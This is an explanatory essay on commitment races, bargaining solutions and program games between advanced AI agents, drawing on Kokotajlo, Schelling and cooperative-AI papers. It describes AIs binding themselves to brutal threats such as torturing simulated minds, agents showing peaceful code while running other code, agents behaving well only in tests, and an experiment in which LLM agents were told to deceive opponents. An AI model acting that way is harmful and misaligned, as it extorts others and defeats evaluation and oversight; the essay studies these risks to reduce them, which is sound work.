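Committing first helps an agent only if the other agent knows about the commitment when it chooses. Suppose one agent commits on Monday to taking 60 and tells nobody, and the other commits to 60 on Friday. The first agent gains nothing by committing earlier, because the second didn't know about it. An agent can also have an advantage before it commits. If others can predict that it will commit to 60 next year whatever they do, they have a reason to settle for 40 today.

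According to Kokotajlo, the deciding factor is what each agent has learned when it makes its choice. A consequentialist adapts to every commitment it knows about, so learning of another agent's commitment can put it at a disadvantage.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, illustrates this with a story set in 2050 (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). People in a utopia simulate alternative histories, and in some of them they find an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI expects civilisations elsewhere to simulate it, and has committed to simulating them in return and torturing them unless they make paperclips. The people check its code, see that it is not bluffing and start making paperclips. They would have been safer if, before running the simulation, they had committed never to concede, because the AI would then have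 had nothing to gain by threatening them.

An agent can learn about other agents just by reasoning about them, so an agent in a race to commit may want to do so before it has thought very much. Kokotajlo connects this to updatelessness, which means following whatever policy one would have chosen before learning about one's situation. An agent that makes itself updateless in effect makes many commitments at once. If it thinks for longer beforehand, it will choose a better policy, but it may also discover something that weakens its position. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself, and writes that he is now glad he could not make the resolution binding.

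### Two ideas of what is fair

Agents can end up in a disastrous conflict without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, neither can back down, and they fight an all-out war.

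The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of its own maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A side's maximum gain is the most it could get without leaving the other side worse off than if they had not agreed.

If two agents both want as much as they can get of the same resource, both solutions split it evenly. The solutions can differ when one agent has less use for the resource. Suppose agents A and B have 100 star systems to divide and get nothing if they disagree. A wants as many as possible, while B needs two thirds of them for a project and has no use for the rest. A could gain at most 100, and B at most about 67.

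| | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| A receives | 50 | 60 |
| B receives | 50 | 40 |
| Product of the gains | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| A's gain as a fraction of its maximum | 50% | 60% |
| B's gain as a fraction of its maximum | 75% | 60% |

B can defend the Nash solution by saying that it would never have got more than two thirds of the systems, so its modest needs are no reason to give it less than half. A can reply that an even split gives B three quarters of the most it could have hoped for, but gives A only half of the most A could have hoped for.

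If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands 60 systems and B demands 50, but there are only 100. Each regards its own demand as fair and the other's as bullying. If they had swapped principles, A would have demanded 50 and B 40, leaving ten systems unclaimed. A clash therefore requires each agent to hold the principle that favours it. That might happen by chance, but agents also have a reason to find the more favourable principle convincing.

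Either solution would have been better for both agents than war. They could have settled on one if they had talked first, but each had committed early so that others could not influence what it demanded. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing this outcome, though he does not claim that it is the most likely one.

### How often commitments would clash

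The chance of a clash depends on what each agent expects the other to do. Suppose the two agents with 100 to share must commit at the same moment, again to either 60 or 40. If both commit to 40, they split the remaining 20 and end up with 50 each. The table shows what one agent gets.

| | The other commits to 60 | The other commits to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| It commits to 60 | 0 | 60 |
| It commits to 40 | 40 | 50 |

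An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. This game has two equilibria in which one agent takes 60 and the other takes 40, but two similar agents that have never met have no way to decide which of them gets the 60. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each commits to 60 with the same probability, *p*. This probability has to make the two choices equally good, because otherwise both agents would always pick the better one:

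60(1 − *p*) = 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*)

The solution is *p* = 0.2, so each agent commits to 60 a fifth of the time and they clash in 4 per cent of meetings. Each gets 48 on average, less than the 50 they would get if both always committed to 40.

Suppose a clash means war, and each agent loses 100. The left side of the equation becomes 60(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, and *p* falls to one in fifteen, or about 6.7 per cent. Only 0.44 per cent of meetings end in a clash. If each agent loses 1,000 in a clash, they clash about once in 11,000 meetings.

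The average loss from clashes also falls, from 0.44 per agent in each meeting when the loss from a clash is 100 to 0.09 when it is 1,000. In this model, making clashes more damaging reduces the expected harm, because the agents moderate their demands by more than enough to offset the extra damage.

That result depends on the agents' beliefs being accurate. Suppose each agent loses 100 in a clash and thinks the other has a 5 per cent chance of committing to 60, rather than the equilibrium figure of 6.7 per cent. Committing to 60 then seems worth 52 on average, and committing to 40 only 49.5, so both agents commit to 60 and clash every time. Agents that have never met have no record of each other's behaviour with which to correct even this small error.

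Larger stakes may not make clashes rarer if agents keep making the same errors. Suppose 5 per cent of agents are wrongly certain that the other side will yield, while everyone else commits to 40. Two of the mistaken agents meet, and clash, in one meeting in 400, however bad clashes are. The expected harm therefore grows with the severity of a clash: the average loss per agent is 0.25 if a clash destroys 100, and 250 if it destroys 100,000. Agents have more reason to check their beliefs when the stakes are high, but in a commitment race they also have a reason to commit before checking.

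The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone else. Two AIs might carry out their threats by creating suffering minds that neither of them cares about. If doing this leaves them no worse off than the failed deal alone, they will still clash in 4 per cent of meetings, even when the suffering is vast.

### Models and an experiment from economics

Economists studied clashing commitments long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, quote an example from his later work. Union leaders who want a raise of $2 persuade their members that the company can afford it and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. The leaders then cannot accept $1.60 without losing their positions. If the managers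 have made similar promises to their shareholders, neither side can back down.

Vincent Crawford published a formal model of this in 1982. Two negotiators make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns the penalty it would face for backing down, then decides whether to do so. Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford found that when high penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some possibility of disagreement. Each side is tempted to make a tough demand because the other can probably back down with little penalty. Occasionally, both then find the penalty too high to back down, so they fail to agree.

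Clashes are much more common in a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen. Each negotiator can try to commit at a small cost, and each attempt works with probability *q*. If attempts can fail, the only reasonable outcome is that both sides try, and they reach an impasse with probability *q*². If attempts work 90 per cent of the time, the two sides reach an impasse 81 per cent of the time.

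A simplified version shows why. Suppose A and B have 100 to share, and each can try to commit to taking all of it. Each attempt works 90% of the time, and if both fail, they split the 100 evenly. If B tries and succeeds, A gets nothing whatever it does. If B tries and fails, A gets 50 if it did not try and 95 on average if it did. So A should try, and by the same reasoning so should B. Each then gets 9.5 on average, instead of the 50 each would have had without commitments. If commitments never failed, A would gain nothing by trying against B, and Miettinen and Perea note that it would do better to stay flexible and accept B's offer.

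A risks so little here because an impasse is no worse for it than surrendering everything. If each side lost 100 in an impasse, A's attempt would on average lose it 81 and gain it 4.5. The model therefore suits strikes and stalemates better than threats of mass suffering.

The outcome also depends on how long commitments last. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2014) studies commitments that decay at random. The two sides hold out with incompatible offers until one commitment decays, so the clash delays agreement but doesn't prevent it. In Miettinen and Perea's model, commitments lapse after every round and the two sides take turns making offers. They agree at once, because the side making the offer can see what the other has committed to and adjust its offer accordingly.

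Commitments that will probably fail do little damage. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that as the power to commit shrinks towards zero, the results approach a generalized Nash bargaining solution. In Rasmusen's model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of a breakdown. Two similar players in this model split the surplus evenly.

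The dangerous commitments, then, are reliable, lasting and made without sight of the other side's. Humans seldom manage to make commitments of that kind.

People who can make such commitments in a laboratory do surprisingly well. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena, Germany, divide 12 euros in pairs. In one version, which 96 of them played, both partners made irrevocable commitments at the same time, and then one of them proposed a division. If they didn't reach a deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In theory, the responder would commit to taking 10 euros, but nearly everyone in both roles ended up committing to 5 or 6, and incompatible commitments almost disappeared.

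The students could have disagreed about fairness much as Kokotajlo's two AIs do. An equal split of the money gives each person 6 euros, but an equal split of the gain from reaching a deal gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5. If proposers had insisted on 7 and responders on 6, they would have clashed. They learned not to, but they had sixteen rounds of practice, each with a new partner, and all attended the same university. Two AIs that commit once, before they meet, might have neither practice nor a shared convention.

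### Why rational agents end up in costly conflicts

Commitment races are one answer to the older question of why two sides fight at all. War destroys things they could have shared, so there should be some peaceful agreement that both would prefer. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, calls this an inefficiency puzzle and says that researchers have mostly explained it by problems of information and of commitment. James Fearon set out both explanations in 1995. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask the same question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, and add miscoordination and preferences for conflict to the list of causes.

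Private information matters because it can lead the two sides to disagree about who would win. Suppose they are fighting over 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. If both think A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, A expects 50 from war and B expects 30, so both would prefer an agreement that gives A anything between 50 and 70. But if A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, A will not accept less than 70 and B will not accept less than 50, so no division of 100 can satisfy them both. Each could show the other its evidence, but that might reveal its weaknesses. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects this problem to be severe between humans and AI systems, whose capabilities are hard to measure.

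Two sides that agree about the facts can still go to war if they can't commit to keeping their promises. Suppose A's chance of winning is 60 per cent today and will be 90 per cent next year. Next year A would expect 80 from a war, so B could hope to keep at most 20, whereas B can expect 30 if it fights now. A would promise to leave B 35 in return for peace, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. Goldstein points out that AI capabilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps, which would make such promises especially hard to trust.

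Miscoordination occurs when agents choose incompatible strategies, although each is doing its best given what it expects the other to do. It can occur even when their interests agree completely, as when two people have to meet in New York and have not settled on a place. It can also occur when they want different agreements, as in Chicken or the 60/40 game. Goldstein adds that human enemies often limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as cities and national borders. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, so there would be fewer boundaries that both sides had reason to respect.

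A spiteful agent, by contrast, may prefer conflict to every possible agreement. If it does, the resulting war is not a costly conflict in the strict sense, though it can still be terrible for everyone else.

Better technology could remove some of these causes. DiGiovanni and Clifton show in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents* that suitable commitment devices would always make an efficient equilibrium available. For example, an agent could commit to cooperate, or to reveal its private information, only if the other agent's device would do the same. Programs that read each other's code are one way to build such devices. But when there are several efficient equilibria, the agents may still aim for different ones. Commitment races are a problem of this kind, and firmer commitments do not solve it. In the 60/40 game, the agents clash even though both know all the payoffs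 and can bind themselves perfectly.

### Would capable agents see the trap?

People can see the danger in commitment races after a few minutes' thought, so one might expect a highly capable AI to avoid them. For example, an agent splitting 100 with another agent could commit to demanding 50, which is compatible with the other agent also demanding 50.

Kokotajlo replies that an agent in a race has to weigh the benefit of learning more against the benefit of committing early. The pressure to be early leads it to commit sooner than would otherwise be wise, so it may know less when it commits than the people who now worry about this problem. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take most of a growing pot and end the game. Both gain if they keep passing, but each wants to take the pot just before the other does.

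The option of committing to 50 helps if both agents see an even split as the obvious one. It would not have helped the two AIs with 100 star systems, because they disagreed about which split was fair.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* disputes the idea that agents must commit in a hurry. An agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitments, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for others to simulate. In principle it could study bargaining for centuries, as long as it did not look closely at any particular rival. This is a good reply, but it is hard to think about bargaining without thinking about how others will bargain, and the post's author later conceded that an agent might imagine a rival too accurately by accident.

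Another ground for optimism is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo offers five reasons why this may be a poor guide to AI:

- AI systems could bind themselves much more firmly, by changing their own code. A friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It was harmless because she could not have kept it up.
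- They could also make their commitments easier to believe.
- Some of them would be harder to retaliate against than any human.
- They might care less about their reputations, because one threat could be devastating enough to settle everything. They might also doubt that there are other powerful agents around who would exploit a show of weakness.
- Humans do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where there is no government, and an AI should be less likely to do these things than we are.

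The last of these reasons seems the most important. Many people would pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries, largely because the police make it dangerous. Institutions make extortion rarer among humans than their willingness to pay would suggest, so its rarity is little evidence of how agents behave without institutions. AI systems might build institutions too, but policing agents in different galaxies would be difficult. We can't infer from any of the five reasons how often threats would occur. Kokotajlo described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, although in 2020 he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

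He also considers the objection that an AI foolish enough to commit before everyone else would fall for many other bad arguments for acting in haste, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it. The argument for committing early is stronger than the objection implies, because the agent that commits first in the 60/40 game does get 20 more.

### Making a clash less harmful

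The 2025 post also proposes a way to make clashes less damaging. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie before seeing what the other has chosen. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If each starts with 50, both end with 47, so they lose 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it.

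The second rule deters excessive demands. Without it, an agent would risk nothing by asking for too much. It could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting an agent that asks for only 30, and would still get 49 per cent if it met a tougher one.

If A and B had followed these rules when they divided the star systems, with A demanding 60 and B demanding 50, A would have ended with 40 systems and B with 30. They would have destroyed 30 systems over a disagreement about 10. That is wasteful, but much better than all-out war. The rules would help less with a large disagreement. If both had demanded 60, each would have kept only 20.

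Within days, the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw in the claim that agents can easily escape the race. Suppose A has committed to refusing unfair demands. It might want to make an exception for an agent that committed to an unfair demand without foreseeing the exception. The exception could not have encouraged that agent, so A seems to lose nothing by giving in, and it avoids a fight. But if A reasons this way, rash commitments succeed again, and agents again have a reason to race.

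On 13 April 2025, the author gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. Three days later, the author wrote that commitment races might remain a serious problem, and claimed only that the rules would keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster. The rules would do this only if both agents had chosen mild punishments in advance, but Kokotajlo's two AIs chose heavy ones to deter bullies.

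## Programs that read each other's code

Agents in a commitment race clash because each binds itself before it can see what the other has done. AI systems may be able to avoid this, since one program can read another's code before either acts. Agents that can inspect each other's code, preferences or reasoning are called transparent agents.

As in the example of the AI that could see its targets' beliefs, better information makes threats less likely to fail but also more profitable. Transparency could therefore either reduce or increase the number of threats that are carried out.

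### A program that cooperates with its copy

Most work on the subject starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what one player gets.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| It defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who meet once therefore both defect and get 0, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

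In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets players submit programs that can read each other's code before acting, a setup called a program game. He proposes a very short program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 0, because the texts no longer match and the other program defects. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and no court enforces cooperation. The argument works for any payoffs that make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection.

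McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998) described this program before Tennenholtz did, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022).

Conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, for example, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Tennenholtz's program avoids this problem because its action depends on a comparison of the two programs' texts, not on the other program's action.

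This works only if the two texts match exactly. One extra space in either program makes both defect, and two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce the same text. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

### Programs that do not need an exact copy

A program can also run the other program and see what it does. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. He compares it to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

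Suppose the small probability is 5 per cent. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. After about 20 levels on average, one simulation cooperates without running another simulation. The program that ran it cooperates in response, and so does every program above that, so both players always cooperate. A player who always defects gets 3 only one time in twenty, or 0.15 on average, much less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

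This is harder with three players because each program has to simulate two others and, as Cooper and colleagues point out, the simulations multiply. With the same 5 per cent, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so there would be more than 600 at the tenth level.

A third method is to look for a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that defects unless it can prove, within a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each copy's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem in logic by Martin Löb. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove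 the statement. Here, a proof that the programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists.

The same logic can produce bad results. Duclaux and colleagues also consider a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, because finding a proof of defection would cause them to defect, which would make the proof correct.

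Proof searches could also lead programs to carry out threats by mistake. A program might be written to carry out its threat unless it can prove that the target will give in. If that proof is too long to find, the program would harm a target who was going to give in.

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight such programs play against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the payoffs in the table. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. In a variant with ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations ended that way. These results are encouraging, but they cover a small set of programs in a game without threats.

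### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

Programs that reward and punish can support many outcomes besides cooperation. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that in two-player games with a finite number of strategies, suitable conditional commitments can make any possible outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. The commitments are voluntary, because each player can still choose to play the original game.

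Tennenholtz had proved a narrower version, in which the players' random choices are independent. Kalai and colleagues add lotteries that the players run together. Each commitment device supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as either number is, so neither player can rig the lottery.

The theorem covers extortion as well as cooperation. Suppose two agents have 100 to share and either can destroy all of it. Neither can guarantee itself more than 0, so any way of dividing the 100 can be an equilibrium.

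For example, suppose one agent submits a program that takes 90 if the other program accepts 10, and otherwise destroys everything. The other agent submits a program that accepts 10 or more and refuses anything less. The second agent can't do better, because any other program would leave it with 10 at most. The first can't either, because the second agent's program would refuse a higher demand. This is therefore an equilibrium, and it would still be one if the agents swapped programs.

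The running example works the same way. The threatener can harm the target whatever the target does, so the target can guarantee itself only −100. The threatener can guarantee itself 0 by doing nothing. There is therefore one equilibrium in which the target pays 10 to avoid the harm, and another with no payment and no harm.

Some equilibria leave both sides worse off than they could be. Suppose the threatener's program harms the target half the time if it is paid 10, and always if it isn't. The target's program pays only this exact program. The target then averages −60, compared with −100 if it refused. The threatener averages 9, and would get at most 0 if it switched to another program. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, although both would be better off if the threatener took the money and did no harm.

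The agents therefore still have to choose among equilibria, and each submits its program without seeing the other's. If both submit the program that takes 90, the programs destroy everything even though each reads the other perfectly. This is a commitment race between the people or AI systems that write the programs.

Kalai and colleagues recognise the problem and compare it to a buyer and a seller who each pick a contract from a large pile in an estate agent's office. A sale goes through only if both sign the same one, which is unlikely unless they talk first. Two agents that can talk and both want the 90 could also agree to let a joint lottery decide who gets it. This would give each 50 on average, but both would have to submit the lottery.

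### Who gains from being read

As in a commitment race, an agent that demands 90 out of 100 benefits from having its code read if the other agent will adapt by accepting 10. Once the demand is fixed, reading it also helps the adaptive agent, since 10 is better than nothing. But adaptive agents end up with the smaller share because others expect them to adapt and so demand more.

An agent would have no reason to demand 90 if everyone it might meet insisted on 50. But if more than five ninths of them adapt to its demand and the rest insist on 50, demanding 90 earns it more than 50 on average. When the share that adapts is just above five ninths, almost four in nine of the agent's meetings end with everything destroyed.

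An agent that can also read the others' code does even better. It can demand 90 from agents that adapt and settle for 50 with agents that insist on 50. Nothing is destroyed, and only the adaptive agents lose out.

The table shows the average outcomes in the running example if one side can read the other perfectly. As before, the threatener has bound itself, and a fifth of targets refuse because they wrongly think it is bluffing.

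| | Threatener's gain | Target's loss | Part of the loss due to executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side can read the other | 7.6 | 28 | 20 |
| Only the threatener can read | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the target can read | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A threatener that can read its targets' code doesn't threaten the one in five that would refuse. If the targets can read the threatener's code instead, they see that the threat is real and give in. The harm is prevented in either case, but the threatener gains more in the second.

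The table leaves out threats that nobody would make without transparency. Suppose nine in ten targets would refuse to give in because they think the threatener is bluffing. The threatener would then lose 0.8 per threat on average, so it would not make any. But if targets could read its code and see that it was bound to carry out its threats, they would all give in. It would gain 10 per threat, and each target would lose 10 instead of nothing.

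The table also assumes that targets refuse only because they don't believe the threat. Some targets may refuse threats as a matter of policy, even when they know the threat is real. If only the target can read the other's code, the threatener will not know about this policy in advance and will carry out its threat.

Having readable code can also harm a target. A threatener who reads the code may learn which outcomes the target most wants to prevent and how much it would give up to prevent them. The threatener can then choose a worse threat or demand more.

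### Revealing private information on conditions

Private information can lead to war, but sharing it can expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) illustrate this with a war over territory in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

Suppose country A offers country B a share of a territory worth 100. If they go to war instead, each loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. B has a 60 per cent chance of winning if its army is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak, so it expects 50 from a war if strong and 20 if weak. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is weak.

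If A offers 50, B always accepts and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A gets 30 on average. Offering 20 gets A an average of 70 across both cases, so A makes the low offer, and war breaks out one time in five.

A strong B could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also learn which of two places holds B's weak point. A would not attack without knowing this, since a wrong guess would lose it more than a correct one would gain. Once A knew the location, it could launch a sneak attack that reduces B's payoff by 15, leaving B with 35 instead of the 50 it expects from war. B therefore keeps the inspectors out.

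DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure depend on the other side's commitments. B's program could reveal everything to a program that is bound not to attack and to give B 55 if B is strong and 20 if B is weak, and reveal nothing to any other program. A would then get 73 on average instead of 70, and a strong B would get 55 instead of 50.

They prove that every outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each agent at least what it can guarantee itself, given what it knows. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one that could not be improved for any agent without making another worse off. The result rests on several assumptions:

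- The agents start with the same beliefs about how likely the different possibilities are.
- They can withhold information, but they can't fake it.
- They can all see the same random signal, which lets them coordinate their choices.
- Their commitments can depend on each other's commitments, and they always carry them out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that does this. It builds on Oesterheld's but uses shared random numbers so that all the simulations stop together, which solves the problem of multiplying simulations. It also hides how deep in the chain of simulations each run is, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate there and then defect in the real game.

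Like the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, DiGiovanni and Clifton's result allows extortionate outcomes, and the agents still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

All of these results assume that the code each program reads is the code that will run. An agent could show peaceful code and run something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton regard this as an obstacle, and add that code may reveal private information as soon as another agent reads it.

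One proposal is to separate the code for an agent's strategy from its private information. Another is for each agent to put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies inspect each other and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The agents would still have to trust the box and believe that the copies match the originals.

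In AI systems built on neural networks, commitments may be spread across billions of numbers rather than written in readable rules. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents would understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible systems.

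Proving a threat may be easier than proving peaceful intentions. A threatener has to show that one machine will carry out the harm and that nobody will stop it, while an agent that promises not to attack has to show that none of its machines will attack, including any it has hidden. If agents could verify individual machines but not search for hidden ones, transparency might help threateners more than peaceful agents.

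Suppose players can verify so little about each other's programs that each can always replace its own with one that looks the same to the other player but takes a different action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, unless the players choose their programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the ordinary game without programs, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

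This applies to threats too. In the running example, neither paying nor causing harm is worth doing for its own sake, so the only outcome left is one with no payment and no harm. But real threateners can usually see whether the target has paid, and can respond to that even if they can't read the target's code.

Testing a program has a similar weakness. If an agent can tell tests from real encounters, it can behave well in every test and differently in real encounters.

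### How much agents need to see

Agents may not need full transparency to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues also ran their eight programs with partial transparency, where each program received a signal about the other's identity. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about that identity that the signal removed. A program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to the other being one it would cooperate with.

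When programs required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 per cent confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough if the signal was based on behaviour, and 0.07 if it was based on code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

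A small improvement in inspection could therefore make a large difference. But nobody knows where such a threshold would lie for threats, and crossing it might enable extortion as well as cooperation.

### Delay and mistakes

Reading another agent's code takes time, and agents may commit themselves before they have finished. Suppose a threatener's commitment takes effect at once, but the target needs a week to check it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that during that week the target will commit to refusing, and it otherwise gives in, one threat in ten ends in harm.

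The threatener then gains 8.8 on average. If it could delay its commitment until it knew that the target had read its code and had not bound itself to refuse, it would gain 9 and never have to cause any harm. Waiting would gain the threatener only 0.2 more, although it would spare the target an expected harm of 10. It would also give the target more time to bind itself first, so the threatener may well decide not to wait.

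Programs can also misread each other's code. The economist Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that even a small chance of error can remove the advantage of committing first. Suppose binding itself costs the threatener 1, whether or not the threat works, and the target's inspection is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the target were certain that the threatener had bound itself, it would treat any sign to the contrary as an error and pay anyway. The threatener could then save the 1 by not binding itself. But if the target expected that, it would treat any sign of a commitment as an error and refuse. In the only equilibrium where neither side acts at random, the threatener doesn't commit and the target doesn't pay.

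Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that there is also an equilibrium in which the players act partly at random, with a result close to the one when inspection makes no errors. They argued that this equilibrium is the one to expect. In the example, the threatener commits itself about 92 per cent of the time. The target always pays when the inspection shows a commitment, and about 90 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The threatener gets 8.99 on average, compared with 9 if inspection were perfect, and carries out the harm in about one case in a thousand.

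On this view, slightly unreliable inspection does little to protect targets from threats. It also lets the threatener bluff some of the time.

Current evidence on how well AI systems read each other's programs comes from games without threats. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave large language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Models had more trouble with strategies that involved chance. Newer models would probably do better.

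If a target's inspection were wrong 12 per cent of the time, the threatener in the example would bluff more than half the time and still get 8.8. It would carry out the harm in about 0.7 per cent of cases, nearly eight times as often as when inspection is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds of programming per run. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

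The agents told to deceive were the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead the opponent, as judged by another language model. They did not score much better than their opponents. The agents' programs used the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the agents mostly rewrote their programs in response to what they had already seen.

Being able to read each other's code was not enough to make honest agents win in the long run. The researchers estimated which kinds of agent would spread if higher scores made them more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either honest or deceptive agents could take over, depending on which were more common at the start. In a game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their score always took over.

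### When transparency lowers the risk and when it raises it

The expected harm from executed threats depends on how many threats agents make, how many the targets refuse, and how much harm each executed threat causes. In the running example, targets refuse 20 per cent of threats. If transparency reduced this to 2 per cent, the total harm would fall unless agents made at least ten times as many threats or threatened something much worse. Nobody has measured how large these effects would be between advanced agents.

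Transparency probably makes threats less likely to be carried out when both sides can read each other's code accurately and in time. It can make them more likely to be carried out when only one side can read the other's code, or when the reading is inaccurate or too late. Even when transparency prevents a threat from being carried out, the target may have to make more concessions.

Transparency lowers the risk when:

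- both agents can read each other before either binds itself, and can change their demands if these conflict;
- the threatener can see which targets will refuse, and would rather not carry out the harm;
- the agents would otherwise fight because of private information, and can reveal it on conditions;
- the agents have agreed which outcome to aim for, or have agreed on a lottery;
- peaceful agents can prove that they have no hidden means of attack.

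Transparency raises the risk when:

- targets can see that threats are real, which leads to many more threats, but the threatener can't see which targets will refuse;
- agents bind themselves first and read each other afterwards;
- inspection is reliable enough to make threats pay, but makes enough mistakes that some targets refuse real ones;
- the target's code shows a threatener what the target most wants to prevent;
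- the target can see that the threatener is spiteful, which makes its threats credible without any commitment, and some targets refuse anyway.

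## An agent that refuses to give in to threats

A threatener has no reason to threaten a target that it expects never to give in, whether it predicts this by reading the target's code, from the target's reputation or in some other way. An agent might therefore adopt a settled policy of refusing and make sure that others know about it. The policy runs into difficulty when someone threatens the agent anyway.

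### Choosing a policy instead of a response

In the running example, a target that starts thinking only after a committed threatener has approached it will pay, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. A target can do better by choosing a policy of refusal beforehand. If threateners can predict its policy perfectly, they will leave it alone, whereas a policy of paying would attract threats and lose it 10 each time.

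This works only if the target really would refuse, even once it has been threatened and giving in would be better for it. Functional decision theory is an attempt to show that refusing is still rational then. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that an agent following this theory asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, instead of which physical action would. A threatener that predicts the target has to work out what that function will produce, so the output affects both how the target responds to a threat and whether it receives one. Causal decision theory, a leading alternative, considers only the effects of the action itself. An agent following it gives in, because refusing can't undo a threat that has already been made.

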